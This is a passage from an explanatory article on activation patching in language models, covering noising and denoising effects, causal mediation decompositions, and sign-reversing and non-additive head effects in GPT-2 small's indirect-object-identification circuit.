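# Interpreting Non-Additive and Sign-Reversing Effects in Activation Patching

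## What activation patching measures and what counts as a reversed effect

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network produce a given behavior. A researcher runs the network on one input and replaces a single internal activation (a vector of numbers computed by some part of the network) with the activation that the same part produced on a different input. The rest of the computation then runs as usual, and the researcher measures how much the output changes. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a network does by the computations inside it. It is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis. Most of the work concerns language models, but *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) applies it to models that take images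 and text, and *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies it to a classifier of sound recordings.

If replacing a component's normal value damages a behavior, researchers usually conclude that the component helped produce it. Two kinds of result don't fit this interpretation. Sometimes the replacement strengthens the behavior, and often the effects of replacing components one at a time don't add up to the effect of replacing them together. Either result can have several quite different causes.

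### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this running vector, the residual stream, as a communication channel. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its own output back in, so at the end the stream is a plain sum:

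final stream = token embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head compares a query vector with the key vectors of that position and the earlier ones, and turns the match scores into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to sum the value vectors of those positions, applies a linear map, and adds the result to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that which positions a head attends to and what it copies from them are separate matters. An experiment can disturb either one. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer applies a nonlinear function to the vector at each position separately. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) associates MLP layers with transforming features and retrieving facts. A "component", the thing a researcher patches, can be an attention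 head, an MLP layer, or a learned feature, which is a direction in activation space that stands for a recognizable concept.

After the last layer, the model normalizes the final stream and converts it into one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and rescaling the results to sum to one gives each token's probability of coming next. The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. A logit difference of 3 means the right answer is about 20 times as probable as the wrong one, since e³ is roughly 20.

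In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust the logit difference more than the alternatives. If a component raises the logits of both candidate answers equally, the difference doesn't change. The logit difference is also close to a linear function of the residual stream, so a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 always adds 1 to the difference. Its effect on the probability would depend on the starting probability.

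Patching effects need not add, even though the residual stream is a sum of component outputs. Later heads and MLP layers read what earlier components write and apply nonlinear functions to it, so patching an earlier component also changes their outputs. The effects would be roughly additive if each component only wrote to the stream and no later component read what it wrote.

### Clean, corrupted and patched runs

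Activation patching needs a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behavior, and a matched corrupted prompt, on which it does not. Heimersheim and Nanda use "The Colosseum is in", which the model should complete with "Rome", and "The Louvre is in", which it should complete with "Paris".

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, save its activations and record the outcome, here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris".
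2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, save those activations too, and record the same quantity.
3. Run it again on one of the two prompts, but overwrite the output of the chosen component with the value saved from the other prompt. Everything downstream of the component recomputes.
4. Compare the outcome with that of the ordinary run on the same prompt.

A researcher usually repeats the last two steps for every head or layer in the model and averages over many pairs of prompts. In each patched run, only the chosen component carries information from the other prompt. The residual stream that flows past it and the other heads in its layer still carry information from the original prompt. Together, these routes around the component make up its bypass.

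The experiment can find only components whose output differs between the two prompts. The Colosseum and Louvre prompts are both English sentences about the location of a landmark, so a component that responds only to the language of the text has the same output in both, and swapping that output does nothing. To locate that component, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence instead.

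Step 3 puts either a corrupted value into the clean run (noising) or a clean value into the corrupted run (denoising).

noising effect = clean outcome − outcome of the clean run with the component's corrupted value

denoising effect = outcome of the corrupted run with the component's clean value − corrupted outcome

Heimersheim and Nanda treat noising as a test of whether an activation was necessary to maintain the behavior, and denoising as a test of whether it was sufficient to restore it. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) divide the denoising effect by the difference between the clean and corrupted outcomes, so that 1 means full restoration and 0 means no change. The noising and denoising effects of the same component can differ widely, and the formulas of causal mediation analysis explain why.

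Ablation is the more general term for replacing a component's normal output with another value. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over some set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its output on another prompt. Noising is therefore resample ablation with a carefully matched source prompt. "Removing" a head is shorthand for replacing its output, since none of these methods deletes the head.

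### The running example: indirect object identification

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. This task, called indirect object identification (IOI), is still used as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it partly because the right answer is a single token, which makes it easy to score.

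GPT-2 small handles the task well. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the mean logit difference was 3.56, and the model scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time. Three steps are enough to solve the task: find all the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the remaining name.

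Wang and colleagues made their corrupted prompts by keeping the templates but using three unrelated names, as in "Alice and Bob went to the store; Charlie gave a drink to". No name repeats, so the sentence has no single plausible answer. Another common choice is to keep the original two names and change which of them occurs twice. Both prompts then contain a repeated name, so patching gives little information about how the model detects repetition.

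GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Wang and colleagues traced the task to 26 of these heads and sorted them into seven groups. A label such as 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Group | Heads | Role in the IOI task |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about each token to the position after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and signal the repetition |
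| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition by another route, which relies on the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names as the name movers do, but lower the logit of the name they attend to |
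| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over much of the name movers' work when a researcher ablates the name movers |

The duplicate-token and induction heads act at the second "John", and their output there feeds into the S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for subject). The S-inhibition heads act at the last position, where their output enters the name movers' queries and so changes what the name movers attend to. When Wang and colleagues patched this connection for all four S-inhibition heads at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

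Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching, a variant that passes the replaced value only along chosen connections. Their evidence for the two kinds of name mover is fairly direct. They applied each head's weights to a name, as if the head attended perfectly to it, and checked whether that name was among the five highest logits. It was in more than 95% of cases for each name mover, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the negative name movers, they ran the same test with the sign of the head's output flipped and got 98%, compared with an average of 12%. They guessed that the negative heads might lower the model's confidence, which would limit the penalty for confident mistakes during training.

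Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers unexpectedly when they ablated all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated, an effect now usually called self-repair. They labeled a head as a backup if it was outside the other groups and its direct effect on the output exceeded 2% after the ablation. Of the eight heads that met these criteria, four behave much like name movers, while head 11.2 attends mostly to "John" and favors the wrong answer.

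### The sign convention

Suppose the clean outcome is 3 and the corrupted outcome is 0. If noising one component raises the outcome to 3.5, the noising effect is 3 − 3.5 = −0.5. The behavior has strengthened, since the right answer was about 20 times as probable as the wrong one and is now about 33 times as probable. If noising had lowered the outcome to 2 instead, the effect would have been +1, which is the ordinary result for a component that supports the behavior.

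Denoising follows the same rule. If patching a clean value into the corrupted run raises the outcome from 0 to 0.8, the denoising effect is +0.8, and if it lowers the outcome to −0.8, the effect is −0.8. In both noising and denoising, a positive effect means that the component's clean value supported the correct answer more than its corrupted value did, given the rest of that run.

Papers use different sign conventions, so a reader comparing them has to check each one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* and *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) subtract the patched outcome from the clean one, as above. Wang and colleagues plot the change in the logit difference, so a head that helps appears as a drop and the component in the example would score +0.5. The survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) uses both orders. Its equation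 for the indirect effect subtracts the patched outcome from the original, but the caption of its explanatory diagram subtracts the original outcome from the patched one.

An effect counts as reversed only if its sign is the opposite of what was expected. In the example, the expected sign comes from the prompts. Moving from the corrupted prompt to the clean one raises the outcome by 3, but the component's noising effect has the opposite sign. The expected sign can also come from a hypothesis about the component, such as the idea that a head that attends to "Mary" must help produce "Mary".

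### Three observations to keep apart

Papers on patching often discuss reversed and non-additive effects together, but they are different observations and need different measurements. GPT-2 small shows both kinds of effect on the IOI task. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured its heads again on 1,000 pairs of prompts, using three-name prompts like those of Wang and colleagues as the corrupted prompts.

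An effect can have the unexpected sign. For example, the negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10 have noising effects of −1.25 and −0.83, so the model favors the correct name more strongly when either head takes its corrupted value. A single noising experiment, averaged over prompts, is enough to show this.

Another kind of reversed effect is one whose sign changes with context. Backup head 11.2 has a noising effect of −0.36 in the otherwise intact model, but +0.24 on the same prompts when the name movers are disabled. Detecting this change requires measuring the same component under at least two conditions. Here the conditions differ in the state of other heads, but they could also differ in the kind of prompt.

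Some effects also do not sum. Vaidvanathan and colleagues noised the 26 heads of the IOI circuit together, and the logit difference fell by 4.75. Noising only the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. If these effects were additive, noising all 144 heads would lower it by 6.19, but the measured fall was 3.68, which is less than the fall from noising the circuit heads alone. Only a joint intervention can reveal a shortfall like this.

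Negative effects can be additive. If one head has an effect of +2, another has −0.5, and noising both has an effect of 1.5, the effects simply add. Effects can also fail to add when they are all positive. Two heads that each have an effect of 1 alone might have a joint effect of 3, or 0.5. Heads like 11.2 involve both non-additivity and a negative effect, because their sign depends on other components. When the name movers are noised, noising 11.2 as well adds 0.24 to the damage, although its separate effect is −0.36. The joint effect is therefore 0.60 greater than the sum of the separate effects.

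### Candidate explanations

Effects of the same sign can have different causes. Wang and colleagues took negative results for heads 10.7 and 11.10 as evidence that these heads write against the right answer, and their copying test supported this. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a study of a small transformer that classifies sprays of particles in collider experiments, also reports negative effects, as low as −2.95, from putting clean values of single heads into corrupted runs. Its interpretation is instead that the heads depend on a signal from an earlier head, and that without this signal their clean output does not fit the rest of the run.

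There are four main candidate explanations. In suppression, the component actually works against the behavior, so its indirect effect has the opposite sign to the effect along the other routes. In effect modification, the component helps on some prompts, or in some states of the other components, and helps less or does harm in others. In self-repair, later components change their output after an ablation and make up for some or all of the loss, so a measurement on one component also includes their response. In a measurement artifact, the result comes from the experimenter's choice of prompts, replacement value or metric. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes these choices as often left implicit.

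## Direct, indirect and interaction effects in a patched model

Causal mediation analysis is a branch of statistics that measures how much of a cause's effect passes through a given intermediate variable. Its definitions come mostly from research on people, but they apply to activation patching almost unchanged. They show how a component's noising effect can be negative when its denoising effect is positive.

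The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland published the central definitions of direct and indirect effects in 1992. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) illustrates them with smoking, high blood pressure and heart attacks. If quitting smoking prevents heart attacks, a researcher may ask what fraction of the benefit does not come from a change in blood pressure. Robins and Greenland made this question precise by imagining a person who quits but whose blood pressure stays at the level it would have had if they had kept smoking.

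### The four outcomes

In this example, quitting smoking is the treatment, blood pressure is the mediator, and heart attacks are the outcome. In activation patching, the treatment is the choice of prompt, the mediator is the output of the chosen component, and the outcome is the logit difference. We write a for the clean prompt and a' for the corrupted one. M(a) is the component's value on the clean prompt, and Y(a, M(a')) is the outcome of running the model on the clean prompt with the component set to its value from the corrupted prompt. Y(a), the outcome of an unpatched run on the clean prompt, equals Y(a, M(a)) because overwriting a component with the value it already has changes nothing.

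The prompt and the component's value can each be clean or corrupted, which makes four possible runs. The example outcomes below are for an imaginary component whose corrupted value strengthens the behavior in the clean run.

| Outcome | Prompt | Component's value | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y(a) | Clean | Clean | 3 |
| Y(a') | Corrupted | Corrupted | 0 |
| Y(a', M(a)) | Corrupted | Clean (denoised run) | 1 |
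| Y(a, M(a')) | Clean | Corrupted (noised run) | 3.5 |

The total effect of switching from the corrupted prompt to the clean one does not involve any patching:

total effect = Y(a) − Y(a') = 3 − 0 = 3

### Direct and indirect effects

A researcher can block the route through the mediator by holding the mediator at a fixed value m. The difference that remains between the two treatments is the controlled direct effect:

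controlled direct effect at m = Y(a, m) − Y(a', m)

In a network, this means overwriting the component with the same vector in both runs, such as zeros or its average output. Any remaining difference between the runs' final outputs must come through paths that bypass the component.

The size of this effect can depend on m. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a drug that causes headaches, which lead patients to take aspirin. He imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. If the researcher fixes the aspirin at some positive dose, the drug has a direct effect on recovery. If the researcher fixes it at the amount this patient takes without the drug, which is none, the drug has no direct effect. Pearl calls the effect at the patient's own untreated level the natural direct effect:

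natural direct effect = Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a') = 3.5 − 0 = 3.5

Indirect effects need a different approach, because there is no variable that a researcher could hold fixed to block the direct route. Pearl's solution is to withhold the drug and give the patient as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. The treatment then stays the same and only the mediator changes:

natural indirect effect = Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a') = 1 − 0 = 1

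This is the denoising effect.

For a single pair of prompts, the natural direct effect is the controlled direct effect with m set to M(a'). The two effects differ when averaged over many pairs. Patching from a matched prompt gives the component a different value in each pair, as each patient has their own level of aspirin. Mean ablation gives it the same value on every prompt, like a standard dose. Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that no input produces this average activation, so mean ablation does not define a natural indirect effect.

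In a linear system, the natural direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. In the example, they add up to 4.5, but the total effect is 3.

### The mediated interaction

The missing −1.5 is the mediated interaction:

mediated interaction = Y(a) − Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a') = 3 − 1 − 3.5 + 0 = −1.5

The same expression appears when one subtracts the denoising effect from the noising effect:

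noising effect − denoising effect = [Y(a) − Y(a, M(a'))] − [Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a')] = mediated interaction

Therefore:

noising effect = denoising effect + mediated interaction

In the example, −0.5 = 1 − 1.5. The identity is algebraic, so it holds for any network, component and pair of prompts.

The interaction measures how much the component's effect changes when the bypass switches from corrupted to clean. In the example, switching the component from corrupted to clean adds 1 to the outcome when the bypass is corrupted and subtracts 0.5 when the bypass is clean. The same number measures how much the bypass's effect changes when the component switches from corrupted to clean, so the interaction can't be attributed to either one alone. Switching the bypass from corrupted to clean adds 3.5 when the component is corrupted but only 2 when it is clean.

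The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele published the corresponding decomposition of the total effect in 2013:

total effect = pure direct effect + pure indirect effect + mediated interaction

In the example, the total effect of 3 is the sum of a pure direct effect of 3.5, a pure indirect effect of 1 and an interaction of −1.5. "Pure" is Robins and Greenland's word for what Pearl calls "natural". The "total" version of each effect includes the interaction. The total indirect effect is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is the noising effect, and the total direct effect is 3.5 − 1.5 = 2. A researcher can split the total effect of 3 into 3.5 − 0.5 by counting the interaction in the indirect effect, or into 2 + 1 by counting it in the direct effect.

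A small model from Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis*, makes the three terms visible. Without its random noise, the model is:

M = αX

Y = βX + γM + δXM

Let X be 0 for the corrupted prompt and 1 for the clean one. The pure direct effect is then β, the pure indirect effect is αγ, and the interaction is αδ. Setting α = 1, β = 3.5, γ = 1 and δ = −1.5 reproduces the example. The interaction comes entirely from the product term, which makes the effect of M depend on X.

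The total effect can come entirely from the interaction. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example by Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates certain proteins in the body and then attacks a disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so the pure direct and indirect effects are both zero, although the treatment works. A component that behaved like these proteins would have a denoising effect of zero and a noising effect as large as the total effect.

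VanderWeele later split the pure direct effect into the controlled direct effect at a chosen reference value and a remainder called the "reference interaction", as *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes. The split matters for zero and mean ablation, which use a reference value other than the component's corrupted value. Suppose the outcomes on the two prompts differ by 2.8 when the component has its average output in both runs. The controlled direct effect at that value is 2.8, and the reference interaction is 3.5 − 2.8 = 0.7. If the reference is the corrupted value instead, the reference interaction is zero.

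### Two name movers

The IOI circuit contains interactions as large as the one in the example. Vaidvanathan and colleagues computed the denoising effect, the noising effect and the interaction for every attention head in GPT-2 small. Name mover 9.9 (L9H9 in their notation) has a denoising effect of +2.575, the largest of all 144 heads. Its noising effect is only +0.294, which ranks twelfth, and nine of the eleven heads above it are in earlier layers. The interaction is the noising effect minus the denoising effect, or −2.281, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.066.

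Patching the clean output of head 9.9 into a run on the corrupted prompt moves the logit difference strongly toward "Mary", but replacing that output in a run on the clean prompt reduces the logit difference only slightly. A researcher who only noised single heads would conclude that 9.9 is a minor contributor.

Name mover 9.6 has nearly the same numbers as the imaginary component. Its denoising effect is +1.085, its interaction is −1.558, and its noising effect is −0.473. Wang and colleagues used a copying test to show that this head raises the logit of the name it attends to. Its clean output helps the corrupted run, yet the model also does better on the clean prompt when the head takes its corrupted value. A negative noising effect therefore doesn't prove that a head writes against the right answer.

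The interaction alone is also not enough to identify its cause. Later heads may compensate for the loss of a name mover, or other heads may already supply the same information. Distinguishing these possibilities requires experiments on more than one component.

### Conflicting names

The names of these effects differ between papers, and "natural indirect effect" has two incompatible meanings. Pearl's natural indirect effect is the denoising effect when the corrupted prompt is the reference. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the same name for the noising effect and call the denoising effect the "pure indirect effect". *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper on finding circuits, keeps these names, with a footnote equating its "natural indirect effect" with VanderWeele's total indirect effect and its "pure indirect effect" with Pearl's natural indirect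 effect.

| Formula | Patching term | Robins and Greenland, VanderWeele | Pearl (corrupted prompt as reference) | Vaidvanathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a') | Denoising effect | Pure indirect effect | Natural indirect effect | Pure indirect effect (PIE) |
| Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) | Noising effect | Total indirect effect | No separate name | Natural indirect effect (NIE) |
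| Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a') | None | Pure direct effect | Natural direct effect | Pure direct effect (PDE) |
| Y(a) − Y(a', M(a)) | None | Total direct effect | No separate name | Not used |

Part of the conflict is about which prompt counts as the reference. Pearl's formulas measure the effect of a change from the reference. If the clean prompt is the reference, Pearl's natural indirect effect becomes Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a), which is the noising effect with its sign reversed. Mueller and colleagues define the indirect effect in this direction in their survey, by replacing the mediator in the run on the original prompt, and cite Pearl for it. This reading is defensible, but it means a reader who sees only the abbreviation "NIE" cannot tell which experiment a paper reports.

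*Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* avoids this ambiguity by putting digits in the names of effects. In "natural-100 indirect effect", for example, the digits give the treatment levels at which everything else is held fixed. Interpretability papers could be as clear if they printed the formula or used the terms "noising" and "denoising".

### Two meanings of "direct"

In mediation analysis, a direct effect is the part of the prompt's effect that does not pass through the patched component. Interpretability researchers also use the term for the part of the component's own effect that reaches the logits without passing through any later head or MLP layer. Wang and colleagues used it this way when they selected backup name movers by direct effect on the output.

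Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, measured direct effects of this kind in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. If the scale of the final normalization is treated as fixed, each component's contribution to the logits is its output divided by that scale and multiplied by the matrix that converts the residual stream into logits. This calculation does not require a patched run. A component's "total effect", by contrast, is the full change in the outcome after patching it, including the responses of later components. In mediation terms, this total effect is an indirect effect of the prompt.

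A component's direct and total effects can differ considerably. On multiple-choice questions, Lieberum and colleagues found 45 heads and MLP layers that accounted for 80% of the summed positive direct effects. They patched each one separately and found that the total effects matched the direct effects only loosely. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. They had no satisfying explanation, but suggested that later layers might weaken logits that are too strong, or that mixing activations from two prompts might have side effects.

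Head 18 in layer 24 had an unusually large total effect, which came mostly through later heads. It supplies information that these heads use to find the letter of the correct answer.

Lieberum and colleagues also note that a component's influence through later layers could cancel or outweigh its direct effect. A head whose direct effect favors the right answer can therefore still have a negative patching effect. The mediation formulas include both routes from the component to the output in the indirect effect. Separating them requires a further intervention, such as path patching.

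### Why a network allows all four measurements

Y(a) and Y(a') are the outcomes of ordinary runs. The other two outcomes combine one treatment with the mediator value that the other treatment would produce, and researchers cannot observe them in people. Pearl credits Robins and Greenland with explaining why. To find out how much aspirin an untreated patient would take under treatment, a researcher has to treat the patient, who is then no longer untreated. Randomly assigning patients to two groups does not solve the problem, because the groups contain different people.

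Researchers who study people therefore have to make assumptions. *Model-Robust Direct Effect Under Confounder-Mediator Ambiguity* (Ghassami, 2026) states a standard one, the cross-world condition. Among people with the same measured background characteristics, the outcome a person would have under one treatment, at a given level of the mediator, must be statistically independent of the mediator level that person would have under the other treatment. No person experiences both situations, so no ordinary experiment can test this directly.

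Ghassami also discusses an alternative, the interventional direct effect, which avoids the cross-world condition by replacing each person's own untreated mediator value with a random draw from the values found among similar people. The closest equivalent in a network is resample ablation from an unrelated prompt.

A researcher studying a network does not need these substitutes, because the same model can process both prompts. Two ordinary runs and two patched runs give all four outcomes for a component. These outcomes are exact for that pair of prompts, so the only statistical uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts.

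### The recanting witness

A further problem in mediation analysis, which affects transformers in particular, is that controlled experiments cannot always measure an effect that travels along only some of the paths between a treatment and an outcome. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) derives conditions under which they can. The obstacle is a "recanting witness", a variable that lies on the path of interest but also influences the outcome by another route.

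Suppose a variable Z affects the mediator M, and both Z and M affect the outcome. To isolate the path from Z through M, a researcher needs M to respond to the treated value of Z while the outcome responds directly to the untreated value. Z would need to have two values at once, but an experimenter can set it to only one in each person, so even an experiment that randomizes every variable cannot recover this effect without further assumptions.

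The residual stream creates this situation for practically every component, as Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out. In the IOI circuit, duplicate-token head 3.0 writes to the stream, and S-inhibition head 7.9 reads from it. Heads in later layers can also read head 3.0's output directly. When a researcher denoises head 7.9, its new value reflects what head 3.0 wrote on the clean prompt, but the later heads can still read what head 3.0 wrote on the corrupted prompt.

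A researcher can construct this mixed run in software, and so can measure the effect despite the recanting witness. Path patching even allows a separate choice of value for each connection, which closely follows Pearl's definition of a path-specific effect. The result is still hard to interpret, because later layers receive information about two different prompts at once, in a combination that no single prompt would normally produce. The measured effect reflects how the network handles that combination.

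A recanting witness does not by itself create an interaction, though Vaidvanathan and colleagues treat it as a reason to suspect that noising does not isolate a component's contribution. If all later layers were linear, the residual stream would still carry information around every component, but the interaction would be zero. Conversely, Kawakami and Tian's model has an interaction but no recanting witness, because X is the treatment itself and no other variable affects both M and Y. In a transformer, the residual stream makes mixed inputs unavoidable, and the nonlinearity of the later layers determines how much interaction results.

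### Is the denoising effect the "pure" one?

The word "pure" suggests that denoising isolates what a component does alone and that noising adds contamination. Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe the denoising effect as flowing exclusively through the component. They prove this in the sense that only the component brings in information from the clean prompt, since the bypass stays at its corrupted value in a denoised run.

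That is different from being independent of context. Let h and h' be the component's clean and corrupted values, and let r and r' be the clean and corrupted values of the bypass. If Φ is the function by which the later layers turn the two into an outcome, then:

denoising effect = Φ(r', h) − Φ(r', h')

noising effect = Φ(r, h) − Φ(r, h')

Both expressions change only the component and hold the bypass constant, at r' for denoising and at r for noising. "Blocking" the bypass means freezing it at its corrupted value, which still affects the later layers.

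The label "pure" also depends on which prompt is the reference. Swapping a and a' leaves the interaction formula unchanged, but the noising effect with its sign reversed becomes the pure indirect effect, and the denoising effect then contains the interaction. A researcher who calls denoising pure has therefore chosen the corrupted prompt as the baseline, which the mathematics does not require.

Kawakami and Tian show how much the result can depend on the choice of reference. They set β and γ to 0 and α and δ to 1 in their model, and let X stand for cigarettes, M for blood pressure and Y for heart disease. With one common way of splitting the total effect, the harm from smoking more works entirely through blood pressure. When they reverse the comparison without changing the model, none of the benefit from smoking less works through blood pressure.

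Kawakami and Tian's remedy for continuous treatments is to add up small local effects along the range of treatment values, so that reversing the comparison changes only the sign. Two prompts usually have no such range between them. Averaging the noising and denoising effects would also treat the two prompts equally, by assigning half of the interaction to the component. For head 9.9 the average is about 1.43, but reporting both effects is more informative because it shows that the head has a large effect in one context and a small one in the other.

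The IOI results show that a corrupted background can hide a head's effect. Induction head 5.5 has a noising effect of +1.082, the second largest of all heads, but a denoising effect of only +0.020. All nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads rank in the top 26 under noising, but only head 5.5 does under denoising, at nineteenth. Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute the difference to the three-name corrupted prompts, which contain no repeated name for these heads to detect.

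The choice of names probably matters as well. The corrupted prompts use new names, so "Mary" and "John" normally do not appear in them. Even if the clean output of head 5.5 signals a repetition, the name movers have neither name to copy, so the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" can hardly change. Head 9.9 is not limited in this way, because its clean output already carries information about "Mary". The denoising ranking therefore favors heads that write the answer over heads that help find it, partly because of the corrupted prompts used.

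In *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) observe that researchers often consider this interaction a statistical nuisance, but argue that it can carry important clinical information. Vaidvanathan and colleagues recommend treating interactions in networks as potentially informative too. For head 5.5, the interaction accounts for +1.062 of the +1.082 noising effect, so a researcher who removed it would lose nearly all the evidence that the head contributes to the task.

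## Suppression: components that work against the behavior

The simplest explanation for a negative patching effect is suppression, in which the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs and partly cancel. Statisticians also call this inconsistent mediation.

*Suppression effect of body weight on the association between cigarette smoking* gives an example with telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes. The estimated direct effect of smoking on telomere length is −0.072 in standardized units, but the total effect is only −0.061 because the indirect effect through body weight is +0.011. Smokers weigh less on average, and lighter people tend to have longer telomeres, which offsets a little of the direct effect.

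*Equivalence of the Mediation, Confounding and Suppression Effect* (David MacKinnon, Jennifer Krull and Chondra Lockwood, 2000) points out that statistics alone can't distinguish mediation, confounding and suppression. In all three, the estimated effect of one variable on another changes when a researcher adjusts for a third. The difference is causal, since a treatment changes a mediator, while a confounder influences both the treatment and the outcome. If low body weight led people to start smoking, the same coefficients would describe confounding. Activation patching avoids this ambiguity because the researcher chooses the prompt and nothing inside the network can change it.

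Suppression concerns the sign of the indirect effect, so it also differs from interaction, which concerns whether that effect changes with the state of the bypass.

### An additive suppressor

Suppose the outcome is 3 on the clean prompt, 0 on the corrupted prompt, −1 in the denoised run and 4 in the noised run.

noising effect = 3 − 4 = −1

denoising effect = −1 − 0 = −1

mediated interaction = −1 − (−1) = 0

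Without its product term, Kawakami and Tian's model can take the form M = X and Y = 4X − M. Switching the component (M) from corrupted to clean then lowers the outcome (Y) by 1, whatever the state of the bypass, and switching the bypass raises it by 4, whatever the state of the component. A reversed sign therefore requires neither an interaction nor any nonlinearity.

Researchers often summarize a mediator by the proportion mediated:

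proportion mediated = indirect effect / total effect = −1 / 3 ≈ −33%

A negative percentage makes no sense as a share of the total. The direct effect here is 133% of the total, and the component cancels an amount equal to 33% of the total. When there is an interaction, the percentage also depends on which indirect effect is the numerator. For the earlier imaginary component with outcomes of 3, 0, 1 and 3.5, the percentage is 33% using the denoising effect and −17% using the noising effect.

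Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, state that a perfectly linear model always keeps a ratio of this kind between 0 and 1. A variational autoencoder compresses each input into a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. Roy and colleagues changed one group of input features, such as the employment columns of a data table, and measured how far the compressed numbers moved. They then made the same change with one layer frozen at its original activations, and measured how much movement remained:

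mediation ratio = (total effect − remaining effect) / total effect

The additive suppressor is a counterexample. Its total effect is 3. Freezing the component stops it from offsetting the bypass, so the remaining effect is 4. The ratio is (3 − 4)/3, or −33%, even though the model is linear.

This error matters because Roy and colleagues clamp each ratio to the range from 0 to 1, which would give a suppressor the same score as a component with no effect. They also treat the share of ratios outside that range as a measure of nonlinear interaction. A linear suppressor would add to that share, even though it involves no interaction, and a real interaction can produce ratios inside the range. In the earlier example of a drug that works only together with the proteins it activates, the whole effect is interaction, yet the ratio is 0 or 1, depending on which condition is the starting point.

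None of the ratios in Roy and colleagues' experiments fell outside the range, and they concluded that their networks behaved almost linearly. But the networks had no bypass. Each layer received input only from the layer before it, so freezing one layer blocked the change completely, however nonlinear the network was. Roy and colleagues themselves attribute the ratios all being close to 1 to this. In a transformer, which always has a bypass, clamping could hide real suppressors.

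### The negative name movers

The two negative name movers in GPT-2 small, heads 10.7 and 11.10, resemble the additive example. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured both patching effects for each head. Name mover 9.6 is included for comparison.

| Component | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Mediated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive example | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Negative name mover 11.10 | −0.849 | −0.828 | +0.021 |
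| Negative name mover 10.7 | −1.614 | −1.249 | +0.365 |
| Name mover 9.6 | +1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |

Head 11.10 lowers the logit difference by almost the same amount in both backgrounds. Head 10.7 also lowers it in both, but by about 23% less when the bypass is clean. Name mover 9.6 would also look like a suppressor from noising alone, so a negative effect in both backgrounds is much better evidence of suppression than a negative effect in one.

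Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the combination of a negative denoising effect and a positive interaction a "harmful mechanism", which other heads partly counteract. That description may fit head 10.7, but the interaction for head 11.10 is too small to add much.

Even two negative effects don't show how a head lowers the outcome, since it could do so by interfering with a later head. Finding out what head 10.7 itself writes requires looking at its weights.

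### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on ordinary text as well as on the IOI task. They concluded that its main job is to stop the model from repeating words too readily. It does this in three steps:

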